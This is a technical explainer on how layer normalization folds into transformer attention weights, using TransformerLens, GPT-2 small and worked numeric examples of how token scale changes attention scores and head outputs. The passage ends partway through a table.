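# Folding layer normalization into attention weights, and when the folded weights misstate what a head does

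## What layer normalization does before an attention head reads

Layer normalization brings each internal vector in a transformer language model to a standard size before the next part of the network uses it. Folding moves most of this step into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing the model's output. Researchers usually do this to study an attention head, a part of the network that moves information between tokens, by looking at its weights. The remaining part of the step is a division by a number that differs from token to token, so it does not fit into any fixed weight matrix. The folded weights therefore leave out that division, and how much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know.

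### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of d numbers at each token position. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, studied seven models in which d runs from 1,600 to 4,096. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that entry in the vocabulary, and some models add a second vector for the position. Every layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, work from the AI company Anthropic, called this running sum the residual stream. Partway through the model, the vector at one position is

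x = embedding + outputs of all earlier attention heads + outputs of all earlier MLPs,

where an MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Nothing overwrites the stream. A later component can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative.

An attention head carries information from earlier positions to the current one. We write z_j for the residual vector at position j after normalization.

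1. It computes a query q_i = W_Q z_i at the current position i, and a key k_j = W_K z_j at every position j up to and including i.
2. It scores each pair by the dot product s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_h, where d_h is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128.
3. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which gives positive attention weights a_ij that sum to one.
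4. The head computes a value v_j = W_V z_j at each position, averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the stream at position i.

The four matrices only ever act in pairs. Substituting the queries and keys into the score, and the values into the output, gives

s_ij = z_iᵀ W_QK z_j / √d_h, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K,

output_i = Σ_j a_ij W_OV z_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V.

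The QK matrix, W_QK, determines where the head attends. The OV matrix, W_OV, determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position. Many models also add bias vectors to queries, keys and values, which contribute extra terms but don't change these two products. The products are better to study than the four separate matrices because the individual coordinates of a query or key have no inherent meaning. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by that matrix's inverse transpose changes W_Q and W_K but leaves W_QK and the model's behavior unchanged.

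Experiments on a running model cover only the prompts chosen for them, whereas a weight matrix applies to every input. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* for studying GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model. Elhage and colleagues had earlier taken a small model with one attention layer and no MLPs, and multiplied its QK and OV matrices out into tables over the whole vocabulary. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads were mostly copying, meaning that attention to a token made the same token more likely to come next. The tables also revealed mistakes without anyone having to find a prompt that triggers them. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK matrix pairs "keep"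 with the current word, the OV matrix pairs "keep" with the next one, and neither matrix relates all three words.

For most of that work Elhage and colleagues left layer normalization out of the equations, as if z were simply x.

### Four steps, with an example

Layer norm, for short, does four things to a vector x:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ1) / σ(x) + β.

Here μ is the mean of the d entries of x, 1 is the vector of all ones, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The standard deviation of the entries is σ(x) = √((1/d) Σ_k (x_k − μ)²). We can call it the "token scale", because each token has its own value at each point in the model. The model learns the weight vector γ and the bias vector β in training and applies the same two vectors to every token. The table shows each step for the vector x = (9, 3, 1, −5).

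| Step | Numbers in this example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | μ = 2 | (7, 1, −1, −7) |
| Divide by the token scale | σ(x) = 5 | (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4) |
| Multiply by γ | γ = (1, 2, 1, 0.5) | (1.4, 0.4, −0.2, −0.7) |
| Add β | β = (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1.4, 0.4, 0.8, −0.7) |

Modern models normalize only the copy of the stream that goes into a layer and leave the stream unchanged. The stream can therefore keep growing as layers add to it, and it does in the models Gupta and colleagues measured, very steeply in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through each model and found that normalization cut the spread of vector lengths by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the model.

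*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) derives the geometric meaning of the first two steps. Subtracting the mean makes the entries sum to zero, so the vector is orthogonal to the all-ones vector. Its squared length is then Σ_k (x_k − μ)² = d σ(x)², so dividing by σ(x) gives it a length of exactly √d. Every vector therefore lands on a sphere of radius √d in the (d − 1)-dimensional space orthogonal to the all-ones vector. In the example, the squares of (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4) add up to 4, so the length is 2, which is √d for d = 4. Real code adds a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, and *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) shows that this puts the vectors very slightly inside the sphere. Multiplying by γ then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and adding β moves its centre.

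Giving the vectors equal lengths affects which of them can receive the highest attention score. For a given query, the score is a linear function of the vector on the key side. If one such vector lies strictly inside the region that the others span (their convex hull), some other vector will outscore it for every query. Vectors of equal length avoid this because they lie on a sphere, and no point on a sphere lies inside the hull of other points on it. Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with d = 8, once with the division and once without. Between 32.2% and 51.0% of the key vectors in each layer could never receive the highest score without the division, compared with none when it was included. They expect a much smaller effect in wide models, where a vector rarely falls inside the hull of the others anyway.

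Layer normalization also removes the residual vector's mean and length before the head reads it. The parameters γ and β cannot restore them, because γ and β are the same for every token while μ and σ(x) vary by token.

### RMSNorm

Many recent models, including the Llama family, use a variant called RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). They suspected that subtracting the mean was unnecessary and dropped it. RMSNorm divides x by its root mean square, √((1/d) Σ_k x_k²), then multiplies by γ, and usually has no β. For (9, 3, 1, −5), the root mean square is about 5.39, and the result before multiplying by γ is roughly (1.67, 0.56, 0.19, −0.93). That vector also has length 2, but its entries do not sum to zero. RMSNorm therefore maps vectors onto a sphere of radius √d in the full d-dimensional space.

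When the mean of x is already zero, layer norm and RMSNorm agree, since the standard deviation and the root mean square are then equal. In *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) adjust the linear layers upstream so that their outputs always have zero mean, then replace layer norm with RMSNorm without changing any prediction. Trained models already seem to be close to this condition. Gupta and colleagues found that residual vectors have, on average, almost no component along the all-ones vector, in models with either kind of normalization. The difference between the two is therefore minor when reading an attention head, and the trouble comes from the division by a token scale, which both perform.

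### Why only the division resists

A linear map doubles its output when its input doubles, and sends the sum of two vectors to the sum of their outputs. Subtracting the mean is linear because it only removes the component along one fixed direction, and multiplying by γ is linear too. Adding β is a constant shift, which makes the map affine but doesn't undermine the analysis. All three operations can be folded exactly into the head's weights.

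The division fails both tests. Doubling the example vector to (18, 6, 2, −10) raises the mean to 4 and the token scale to 10, so the first two steps return (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4), as before. For the second test, the vectors a = (9, 3, 1, −5) and b = (3, 9, −5, 1) each have a token scale of 5. The first two steps turn them into (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4) and (0.2, 1.4, −1.4, −0.2), which add up to (1.6, 1.6, −1.6, −1.6). But a + b = (12, 12, −4, −4) has a token scale of 8, and the same two steps turn it into (1, 1, −1, −1). The second failure causes more trouble in practice because a residual vector is a sum of the outputs of many components. A researcher who wants to know what each component contributed to a head's input cannot normalize those outputs one at a time and add up the results.

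Elhage and colleagues note that batch normalization uses a fixed mean and variance after training, so it can be folded entirely into the neighbouring weights. Layer norm, however, recomputes σ(x) for every token, which no fixed matrix can do.

The division in layer normalization matters because it is nonlinear. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a post from the AI research company Conjecture, shows that normalization keeps a vector's direction but bends lines and planes, and that a network with layer norm as its only nonlinearity can learn to classify handwritten digits. For some uses, the division hardly matters. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) tests probes, simple linear maps that recover a sentence's syntax tree from a model's internal vectors. The best score was 0.7755 on raw residual vectors and 0.7741 on normalized ones. An attention head is much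 more sensitive to such changes than a probe, though, because the softmax exponentiates differences between scores.

### Three meanings of "linear approximation"

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual workaround, which is to treat σ(x) as a constant so that layer norm becomes an affine map. Researchers have held σ(x) constant, or otherwise replaced layer norm with something linear, in at least three ways, each used to answer a different question.

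- Frozen scale: run the model on one input, record σ(x) at each position, and hold it at that value while separating or changing the components of x. This answers the question of how much each component contributed to what the head received on that input.
- Average scale: replace σ(x) by one number for all tokens, such as its mean over a sample of text. This answers the question of what the head would do if every token had the same scale.
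- First-order expansion: replace layer norm by its derivative at one particular x, including the effect that a change in x has on σ(x). This answers the question of how the head's input would respond to a small change in the residual vector.

In the example of a and b, a frozen scale means dividing both vectors by 8, the scale of their sum, so the parts add up to the normalized sum, (1, 1, −1, −1). *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses the method for this reason, and describes it as a widely applied trick that leaves the computed result unchanged. An average scale may change the result on a particular input, but using it doesn't require an input. Anyone who compares attention scores directly from the folded QK matrix, without measuring σ(x), is implicitly assuming an average scale.

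The term "freezing" can mislead because papers use it for different operations. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) uses it for replacing the scale with an average over prompts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of components that take over when others are switched off, uses "scale freeze" for holding the scale recorded in the intact model, and "full freeze" for holding the recorded mean as well.

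The frozen scale and the first-order expansion are easy to confuse because both start from one measured input, but only the first-order expansion lets σ(x) change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that when one component grows, σ(x) grows too, and every other component shrinks after the division. An ordinary gradient includes this compensation, which a gradient with a frozen scale leaves out. If a component only makes the residual vector 1% longer, the normalized vector also grows by 1% with the scale frozen, but does not change in the first-order expansion or in the model itself. *READ* (2026), a method for explaining the outputs of video classifiers, takes the first-order view of the final normalization and gives no credit for pure rescaling. But a single derivative is reliable only for small changes, and the changes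 in that work were often large. The first block shifted the stream by 97% of its length and the median block by 23.8%, so the method adds up the effect along the whole path of each block's contribution.

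## Folding and centering in GPT-2 small

Elhage and colleagues left layer normalization out of their equations because it merges into the adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling" or, as a footnote in the same paper puts it, "up to a constant scalar". Both phrases refer to the division by σ(x), which is the same for every entry of a vector but varies across tokens. Merging the rest takes a few lines of algebra. OpenAI's GPT-2 small is a convenient example because it has every parameter the algebra involves. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, residual vectors of d = 768 entries, and queries, keys and values of d_h = 64 entries. A layer norm with its own γ and β comes before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding, which is the matrix that turns the last residual vector into a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary.

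Many researchers load GPT-2 through TransformerLens, a Python library for recording and editing a model's internal values. Its `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module folds the layer norms, centers the weights that write to the residual stream, and moves some of the biases. For years the library did all of this by default, so studies that used it usually describe processed weights rather than the ones OpenAI released.

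### Folding the reading weights

Subtracting the mean is a matrix multiplication. The mean of x is 1ᵀx/d, so x − μ1 = Cx, where

C = I − 11ᵀ/d

and I is the identity matrix. For GPT-2 small, C is 768 × 768. Subtracting the mean a second time does nothing, so C² = C. Multiplying by γ entry by entry is the same as multiplying by the diagonal matrix diag(γ). Layer norm therefore becomes

LN(x) = diag(γ) C x / σ(x) + β.

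A head's query is W_Q LN(x) + b_Q, where W_Q is 64 × 768 and the bias b_Q has 64 entries. Substituting the line above gives

q = W̃_Q x / σ(x) + b̃_Q,

with

W̃_Q = W_Q diag(γ) C (64 × 768),

b̃_Q = W_Q β + b_Q (64 entries).

The folded weight and bias have the same shapes as the originals. Key and value weights are folded the same way, and all the heads in a layer share one γ and one β, so a single layer norm is folded into 36 matrices. The MLP's input matrix absorbs the layer norm before it, and the unembedding absorbs the final layer norm.

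Folding multiplies column k of W_Q by γ_k. Centering then subtracts each row's mean from that row, so each row sums to zero. TransformerLens stores these matrices transposed, with shape [12, 768, 64] for a whole layer, so there the mean is over the axis of length 768.

We can check this on the earlier example, x = (9, 3, 1, −5), with γ = (1, 2, 1, 0.5) and β = (0, 0, 1, 0). Layer norm turned x into (1.4, 0.4, 0.8, −0.7). Suppose one row of W_Q is (3, 1, 1, 4) and its bias is 0.5.

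- Without folding, the query entry is 3(1.4) + 1(0.4) + 1(0.8) + 4(−0.7) + 0.5 = 3.1.
- With folding, the row becomes (3, 2, 1, 2) after multiplying by γ, and (1, 0, −1, 0) after subtracting its mean of 2. The folded bias is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The query entry is (9 − 1)/5 + 1.5 = 3.1.

Multiplying the row by γ has to come before centering it. Centering first would give (0.75, −2.5, −1.25, 0.875), which contributes −1.275 to the query instead of the correct 1.6. The bias has to be computed from the original row, because layer norm adds β after multiplying by γ. This gives W_Q β = 1, rather than the −1 that the folded row would give.

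After the weights are folded, a simpler component replaces each layer norm. Its code, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026), subtracts the mean and divides by the token scale σ(x), with the constant ε still under the square root. The subtraction repeats what C already does inside the weights, but this doesn't change the result because C² = C. The component also lets a user record σ(x) and the normalized vector separately, so the scale, which could not be folded into the weights, is easy to measure on any input.

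Folding β has a consequence for the attention scores. We can write u = x/σ(x) for the residual vector after division, and W̃_QK = W̃_Qᵀ W̃_K for the folded QK matrix. The score is then

√d_h s_ij = u_iᵀ W̃_QK u_j + u_iᵀ W̃_Qᵀ b̃_K + b̃_Qᵀ W̃_K u_j + b̃_Qᵀ b̃_K.

The second and fourth terms are the same for every key position j, so they cancel in the softmax. The third term, which we can call the "key-only term", doesn't cancel. It depends only on the key position, so it raises or lowers a token's score by the same amount for every query. The QK matrix therefore doesn't determine the attention pattern by itself, even after folding. A model without query biases can have this term too, since b̃_Q includes W_Q β. GPT-Neo has no biases on its queries, keys or values, so TransformerLens adds them to hold the contributions from β.

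### Centering the writing weights

The matrices that write to the residual stream are the token and position embeddings, each head's output matrix W_O, and the MLP's output matrix. Centering replaces W_O, which is 768 × 64, with C W_O. This subtracts each column's mean, so the entries of the head's output sum to zero. The same applies to the other matrices and to the output biases.

Centering does not change the input that any later layer receives from its layer norm. If the stream holds Cx instead of x, the next layer norm still computes Cx, because C(Cx) = Cx. It also divides by the same standard deviation, because subtracting the mean from a vector does not change its standard deviation. The attention layer or MLP that follows receives the same input and computes the same output y. With centered weights it writes Cy instead of y, so the stream becomes Cx + Cy = C(x + y). The same argument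 applies at each later layer, up to the unembedding.

In the example, suppose a head adds (0, 6, −2, 4) to x. The sum is (9, 9, −1, −1), which has a mean of 4 and a token scale of 5, so it normalizes to (1, 1, −1, −1) before γ and β are applied. Centering the head's output gives (−2, 4, −4, 2). Adding this to x instead gives (7, 7, −3, −3), which has a mean of 2 and also normalizes to (1, 1, −1, −1).

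If all the weights and biases that write to the residual stream are centered, the stream has zero mean everywhere, which Guo and colleagues need for their switch to RMSNorm. Centering also makes the model easier to interpret, because the length of a residual vector no longer includes a component that every layer discards.

The argument requires every component that reads the residual stream to subtract the mean first. RMSNorm does not subtract it, so TransformerLens recommends turning off both centering and bias folding for RMSNorm models, which leaves W diag(γ) as the folded weight. A change log on the project's repository page, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, records another exception. The first attention layer in the Ettin decoder models has no normalization before it, so the stream's mean affects what the layer reads. The developers measured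 this on the 17-million-parameter version and disabled folding and centering for the whole family.

### Moving the value bias

Folding gives each head a value bias b̃_V = W_V β + b_V. The head adds it to the value at every position and then averages the values with attention weights that sum to one. The bias therefore comes through the average unchanged:

Σ_j a_ij (W̃_V u_j + b̃_V) = Σ_j a_ij W̃_V u_j + b̃_V.

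For instance, take two values of 2 and 6, a bias of 1, and attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Adding the bias before averaging gives 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4, and adding it afterwards gives 3 + 1 = 4. The head then multiplies by W_O, so its value bias contributes the constant vector W_O b̃_V at every position in every text. TransformerLens sums these constants over the heads in a layer and adds them to the layer's output bias:

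b_O(new) = b_O + Σ_h W_O^h b̃_V^h,

where h runs over the heads. It then sets the value biases to zero. What remains of a head's output is the part that depends on which tokens it attended to, which is usually the part of interest.

The original and processed models make the same predictions when the head is left unchanged, but some common experiments on the head can give different results in each. One such experiment tests the head's importance by setting its output to zero and measuring how the predictions change. In the original model, this also removes the constant W_O b̃_V, but in the processed model the constant stays in the layer's bias. Replacing the head's output with its average over many prompts avoids the problem because both models then keep the constant, the original in the average and the processed one in the layer's bias. Deleting a single attention weight without rescaling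 the others causes a similar discrepancy because the weights no longer sum to one.

### What stays the same and what changes

The table shows the combined effect of all the default processing steps on GPT-2 small. In one of these steps, TransformerLens subtracts the average over the vocabulary from the unembedding weights, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same number and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

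| Quantity | After processing |
|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Same |
| Logits | Same, apart from one shared shift at each position |
| Queries, keys, attention scores and attention weights | Same |
| Token scale σ(x) | Same |
| Output of the normalization step | No longer includes γ or β |
| Values, and their average in each head | Lose the constant b̃_V |
| Output of each head | Loses the constant W_O b̃_V and its mean |
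| Residual vector | Loses its mean |
| Stored weight matrices and their norms | Different |

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* calls folding "mathematically equivalent" but also warns that the processed model's logits will not match those of the original. The two statements are consistent because folding alone preserves the logits, and the mismatch comes from the shared shift that centering the unembedding introduces.

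Folding leaves queries and keys the same because it only moves part of the normalization into the matrix after it. A further option, off by default, does change them. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into two rotations and a scaling, to factor each QK and OV matrix in a new way. For the OV matrix, all of the scaling goes into the value weights, so the averaged value has the same length as the output that the head computes from it. For the QK matrix, the scaling is split equally between queries and keys, and the attention scores don't change.

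These equalities hold in exact arithmetic, but computers introduce rounding errors. The errors are normally small, but a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, can amplify them if they change which subnetworks a token goes through. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in a half-precision test of one such model, Mixtral, the absolute error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002.

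Programming errors can cause larger differences. The change log on the TransformerLens repository page describes a bug in how the library processed StarCoder2, a code model whose heads share keys and values in groups. The library gave some biases the wrong shape without raising an error, which shifted the log-probabilities by 0.032. After the fix, the difference was below one millionth. Comparing probabilities before and after processing is therefore a useful check, since in theory they should be identical.

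### Why an uneven γ makes the original QK matrix misleading

The folded QK matrix is C diag(γ) W_QK diag(γ) C. Apart from the centering, folding multiplies the entry in row k and column l by γ_k γ_l. If all entries of γ were equal, this would multiply the whole matrix by one number, and the relative sizes of the entries in the original QK matrix would be correct apart from the centering. With γ = (1, 2, 1, 0.5), the factors run from 0.25 to 4, so the ratio of two entries in the original matrix can be off by a factor of 16. For the OV matrix, folding applies γ only on the input side.

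The original matrix also depends on an arbitrary choice made in training. For any dimension k, multiplying γ_k and β_k by 10 and dividing column k of every query, key and value matrix in the layer by 10 leaves every query, key and value unchanged, so the model is the same. But in the original QK matrix, the (k, k) entry becomes 100 times smaller, and the other entries in row k and column k become 10 times smaller. The folded matrix does not change. Any property of the original matrix that this rescaling alters, such as its norm or its largest entries, can't be a fact about what the head does.

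In the numerical example, the folded query row is (1, 0, −1, 0), so the query depends on the difference between the first and third entries of x, and the fourth entry affects it only through the token scale. The original row, (3, 1, 1, 4), has its largest weight on the fourth entry, which wrongly suggests that the query depends most strongly on that entry.

The original matrix is correct when applied to the full output of layer norm, with γ and β included. It is the wrong matrix to apply directly to residual vectors, token embeddings or an earlier head's output, or to study by itself. Folding also changes scores that use the size of a matrix product to measure the connection between two heads.

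### A matrix that contains the token scale

Ferrando and colleagues describe folding slightly differently, and the difference is easy to miss. With σ(z) treated as a constant, they write layer norm as zL + β, where the residual vector z is a row, and credit the idea to 2021 work by Kobayashi and colleagues. Their matrix L does both the centering and the scaling. In the notation used here, it is

L = C diag(γ) / σ(z).

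They then fold L into the next linear layer. The folded weights contain 1/σ(z), so they depend on the input. In the numerical example, the folded query row would be (0.2, 0, −0.2, 0) for x = (9, 3, 1, −5) and (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0) for 2x, although the model computes the same query for both. A QK matrix built this way contains 1/(σ_i σ_j), so it varies across pairs of positions. A text of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 such pairs, including each token paired with itself.

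This amounts to using a frozen scale, so it describes one run of the model rather than the head's weights. Ferrando and colleagues' equations for attention scores and head outputs apply the QK and OV matrices directly to the residual vectors, so in a model with layer norm they are exact only if the matrices contain the token scales. The folded matrices from TransformerLens leave out the token scales, so using them in these equations requires dividing by σ(x) separately. Otherwise, a longer residual vector would produce a proportionally longer query, key or value, apart from the bias.

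### How the defaults changed

Up to version 2, TransformerLens loaded models through a class called HookedTransformer, which processed the weights automatically. On April 17, 2026, the library's main maintainer announced a replacement called TransformerBridge in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026). Larson explained that the old design required reimplementing every model architecture inside the library. TransformerBridge instead wraps the Hugging Face version of a model and leaves its weights unchanged. Users who want the old processing must call `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

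| Option | Effect | Old loader | TransformerBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | Folds γ and β into the reading weights and centers them | On | Off |
| `center_writing_weights` | Centers the weights that write to the stream | On | Off |
| `center_unembed` | Centers the unembedding over the vocabulary | On | Off |
| `fold_value_biases` | Moves value biases to the output bias | On | Off |
| `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` | Chooses new factors for the QK and OV matrices | Off | Off |

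The old loader still works throughout version 3. Larson planned to remove it in the next major version, and TransformerLens' *Model Tables* carries the same notice.

The change can alter a result without causing an error. The TransformerLens migration guide lists W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O among the features that need no changes to existing code, because they have the same names and shapes in both loaders. A script that multiplies W_Q and W_K to get a QK matrix therefore runs under either one, but it returns the folded matrix with the old loader's defaults and the original matrix with TransformerBridge's defaults. For the same model, the two matrices can differ in their singular vectors, norms and largest entries.

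A published analysis of GPT-2's weights is hard to reproduce unless the paper names the loader and its settings. Attention patterns and next-token probabilities are safe to compare across versions, but matrix norms and the lengths of head outputs and residual vectors are not. If the settings are missing but the weights are available, summing a query matrix over its 768 input dimensions is a simple test for folding and centering. The sums are zero up to rounding if the weights were folded and centered, and there is no reason for them to be zero otherwise. The test doesn't work for RMSNorm models, where folding involves no centering.

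Folded weights can always be computed from the original ones, because γ and β are part of the original model, but the original weights can't be recovered from the folded matrix alone, because γ and the row means that centering removed can't be determined from it. TransformerLens processes weights in place, so its developers advise reloading the model to get the originals back. They also recommend the processed weights for attributing a prediction to individual components and describe the results from unprocessed weights as wrong. Those results are wrong if the code leaves out γ, but code that multiplies by the final γ gets the same attributions from the original weights, apart from the shifts due to centering the unembedding and moving the biases.

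The opposite mistake is to apply γ twice. Tuned Lens, a tool for reading a model's provisional predictions at intermediate layers, applies the final layer norm itself. Its developers load GPT-2 small with folding turned off in their tutorial, because folding would also put the same γ into the unembedding.

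## One query and two keys: how the remaining division changes attention and output

Folding leaves the division by the token scale σ(x) outside the weights. This division appears twice in an attention score, because the model normalizes the query's and key's residual vectors separately before comparing them. It appears once more in the head's output, through the values. An example with one query and two keys shows most of the effects, but it needs the full score formula.

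### Four terms with different divisors

We write σ_i for σ(x_i). Replacing each normalized vector u by x/σ in the folded score gives

√d_h s_ij = x_iᵀ W̃_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j) + b̃_Qᵀ W̃_K x_j / σ_j + x_iᵀ W̃_Qᵀ b̃_K / σ_i + b̃_Qᵀ b̃_K.

| Term | Varies with | Divisor |
|---|---|---|
| QK term | Query and key | σ_i σ_j |
| Key-only term | Key | σ_j |
| Query-only term | Query | σ_i |
| Constant | Neither | None |

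The divisors differ because the biases are added after the normalization. The key-only term uses the query's bias in place of its residual vector, so it is not divided by σ_i.

The score can be split like this in only one way. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, proves that a function affine in each of two vectors decomposes uniquely into a term linear in both, a linear term for each vector, and a constant. For example, setting the query's vector to zero leaves the key-only term plus the constant. O'Desky leaves out layer normalization, so the proof applies to the normalized vectors u_i and u_j.

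As before, the query-only term and the constant cancel in the softmax, since scores of 2 and 4 give the same attention weights as scores of 7 and 9. The key bias therefore has no effect, and neither does the part of β that folding moves into it. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) tested this by replacing all the key biases in RoBERTa-large, a text-classification model, with random numbers between −5 and 5. The model's accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.44%. Randomizing the query biases the same way lowered it to 70.07%, because the query bias is part of the key-only term, which does not cancel.

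In GPT-2, the key-only term is too large to ignore. Kamoda and colleagues derived the same expansion for the model's first attention layer and measured how much the attention pattern changed when they removed each part of the score. The parts of the key-only term were among those whose removal changed the pattern a lot.

### Rotary position encoding keeps the other two terms

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so position is already part of x. Many newer models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key, two coordinates at a time, by angles proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on q_iᵀ R k_j, where R is a rotation set by the distance between the two tokens. The usual implementation rotates the key after adding its bias, so the same bias vector points in different directions at different positions.

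The constant becomes b̃_Qᵀ R b̃_K, which varies with distance. If both biases are (2, 0) in one pair of coordinates, the term is 4 for a token attending to itself, 0 at a distance that corresponds to a quarter turn, and −4 at a half turn. The query-only term also varies with distance, so neither cancels. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) contains this calculation for two objects at different positions. The difference between their scores includes a key-bias term that depends on where the objects are but not on what they are. Key biases are irrelevant in a softmax-based head only if the same bias vector reaches every key, although *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) describes them as irrelevant in any such head.

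The QK matrix W̃_Qᵀ R W̃_K also changes with the distance between tokens, because the rotation R depends on that distance. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* keeps one fixed matrix by moving the rotation and the biases into the token vectors on either side. This requires approximately inverting the query and key weights, which the note reports is numerically safe in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The note names Pythia as a family with both biases and rotary encoding. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no biases in these layers and their RMSNorm has no β, so only the QK term remains.

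None of this changes the divisors. A rotation preserves length, and the model applies it after dividing by σ.

### Two keys with different scales

This example uses a head with no rotary encoding and, for now, no key-only term. We apply the folded QK matrix to the residual vectors, divide by √d_h but not by the token scales, and call the result the "raw QK reading". It is 12 for key A and 8 for key B. The token scales are σ(query) = 2, σ(A) = 3 and σ(B) = 1.

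| Calculation | Score of A | Score of B | Attention to A | Attention to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 12 | 8 | 98% | 2% |
| Average scale of 2 for every token | 3 | 2 | 73% | 27% |
| Actual scales | 2 | 4 | 12% | 88% |
| Actual scales, with σ(query) doubled to 4 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 73% |

The model attends mostly to B because it divides each key's raw reading by that key's scale. A's reading is 1.5 times B's, but its scale is three times as large. Dividing both readings by the average scale, 4, makes the attention less extreme but still puts A ahead of B.

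### The query's scale and the sharpness of attention

Both scores contain σ(query), so doubling it halves them both. B stays ahead, but its share of the attention falls from 88% to 73%. In general, the ratio of the two attention weights is

a_B / a_A = exp((8/1 − 12/3) / σ(query)) = exp(4 / σ(query)),

which is about 7.4 for a scale of 2 and 2.7 for a scale of 4. The query's scale acts as a temperature, the usual name for a number that divides all the scores before a softmax. A higher temperature spreads the attention more evenly. *Norm×Direction* (2025), a paper on attention in image models, gives the same account in terms of the query's length: a longer query sharpens the attention, and dividing by a larger σ makes the query shorter.

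A key-only term changes this. Suppose the query bias gives A a raw key-only reading of 4.5 and B one of 0. The model divides each reading only by its key's scale, so A gains 4.5/3 = 1.5 regardless of the query's scale.

- With σ(query) = 2, the scores are 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 for A and 4 for B, and B gets 62% of the attention.
- With σ(query) = 4, the scores are 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for A and 2 for B, and A gets 62%.

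The order of the two keys changes at σ(query) = 8/3, where their scores are equal. As the query's scale grows, the QK term shrinks and the key-only term doesn't, so the head's attention depends less on how well each key matches the query and more on the key-only term, which is the same for every query. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) adds a learned term of this kind to the attention scores and describes it as a gate on each token. A key-only score of 1.5 multiplies A's weight by e^1.5, or about 4.5, before the softmax divides by the total.

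A model without query biases can approximate one by keeping the same vector in every token's residual stream. The match is exact only if σ(query) is the same for all queries, because the model divides that vector by σ(query) but would not divide a real bias.

### The key's scale and the order of the keys

With both keys' raw readings held fixed, B's score in the example is 8/(2σ(B)), so B outscores A only when σ(B) is below 2. At σ(B) = 2, both keys score 2. At σ(B) = 3, the same as A's scale, B's score falls to 1.33 and A gets 66% of the attention.

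Negative readings behave in the opposite way, because dividing them by a larger scale brings them closer to zero. If the raw readings were −12 for A and −8 for B, the scores would be −2 and −4. B has the higher raw reading, but A would get 88% of the attention because its scale is larger. GPT-2's first token is an extreme case, where an exceptionally large scale turns a negative raw reading into high attention.

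In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) studied the general case for heads that put nearly all their attention on one token. They derived when small changes in the lengths of the queries and keys make such a head switch to another token, which they call circuit collapse. Changing the query's length alone can't cause this, but changing the keys' lengths can if the ratio between those lengths shifts by more than the ratio between the keys' scores. They left out query biases, so their result about the query does not cover the example with the key-only term.

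The angle between the keys also affects which one gets more attention. If the keys have similar lengths and the query points along the leading key, a second key at an angle of θ radians to it gets the higher score when its fractional growth in length exceeds the leader's by about θ²/2. At 26 degrees, that is about 10%.

### Each source token's share of the output

With the value bias moved into the layer's output bias, the head's output is

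output_i = Σ_j (a_ij / σ_j) W̃_OV x_j, with W̃_OV = W_O W̃_V.

The OV matrix therefore weights each source token's residual vector by a_ij/σ_j rather than by the attention weight alone. In the example, the weights are 0.12/3 = 0.04 for A and 0.88/1 = 0.88 for B. B gets about 7 times as much attention as A, but its residual vector enters the output with 22 times the weight.

To see the effect on size, we can go back to the head without a key-only term. Suppose W̃_OV x_j has length 12 for A and 6 for B, and both vectors point in the same direction.

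| Calculation | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
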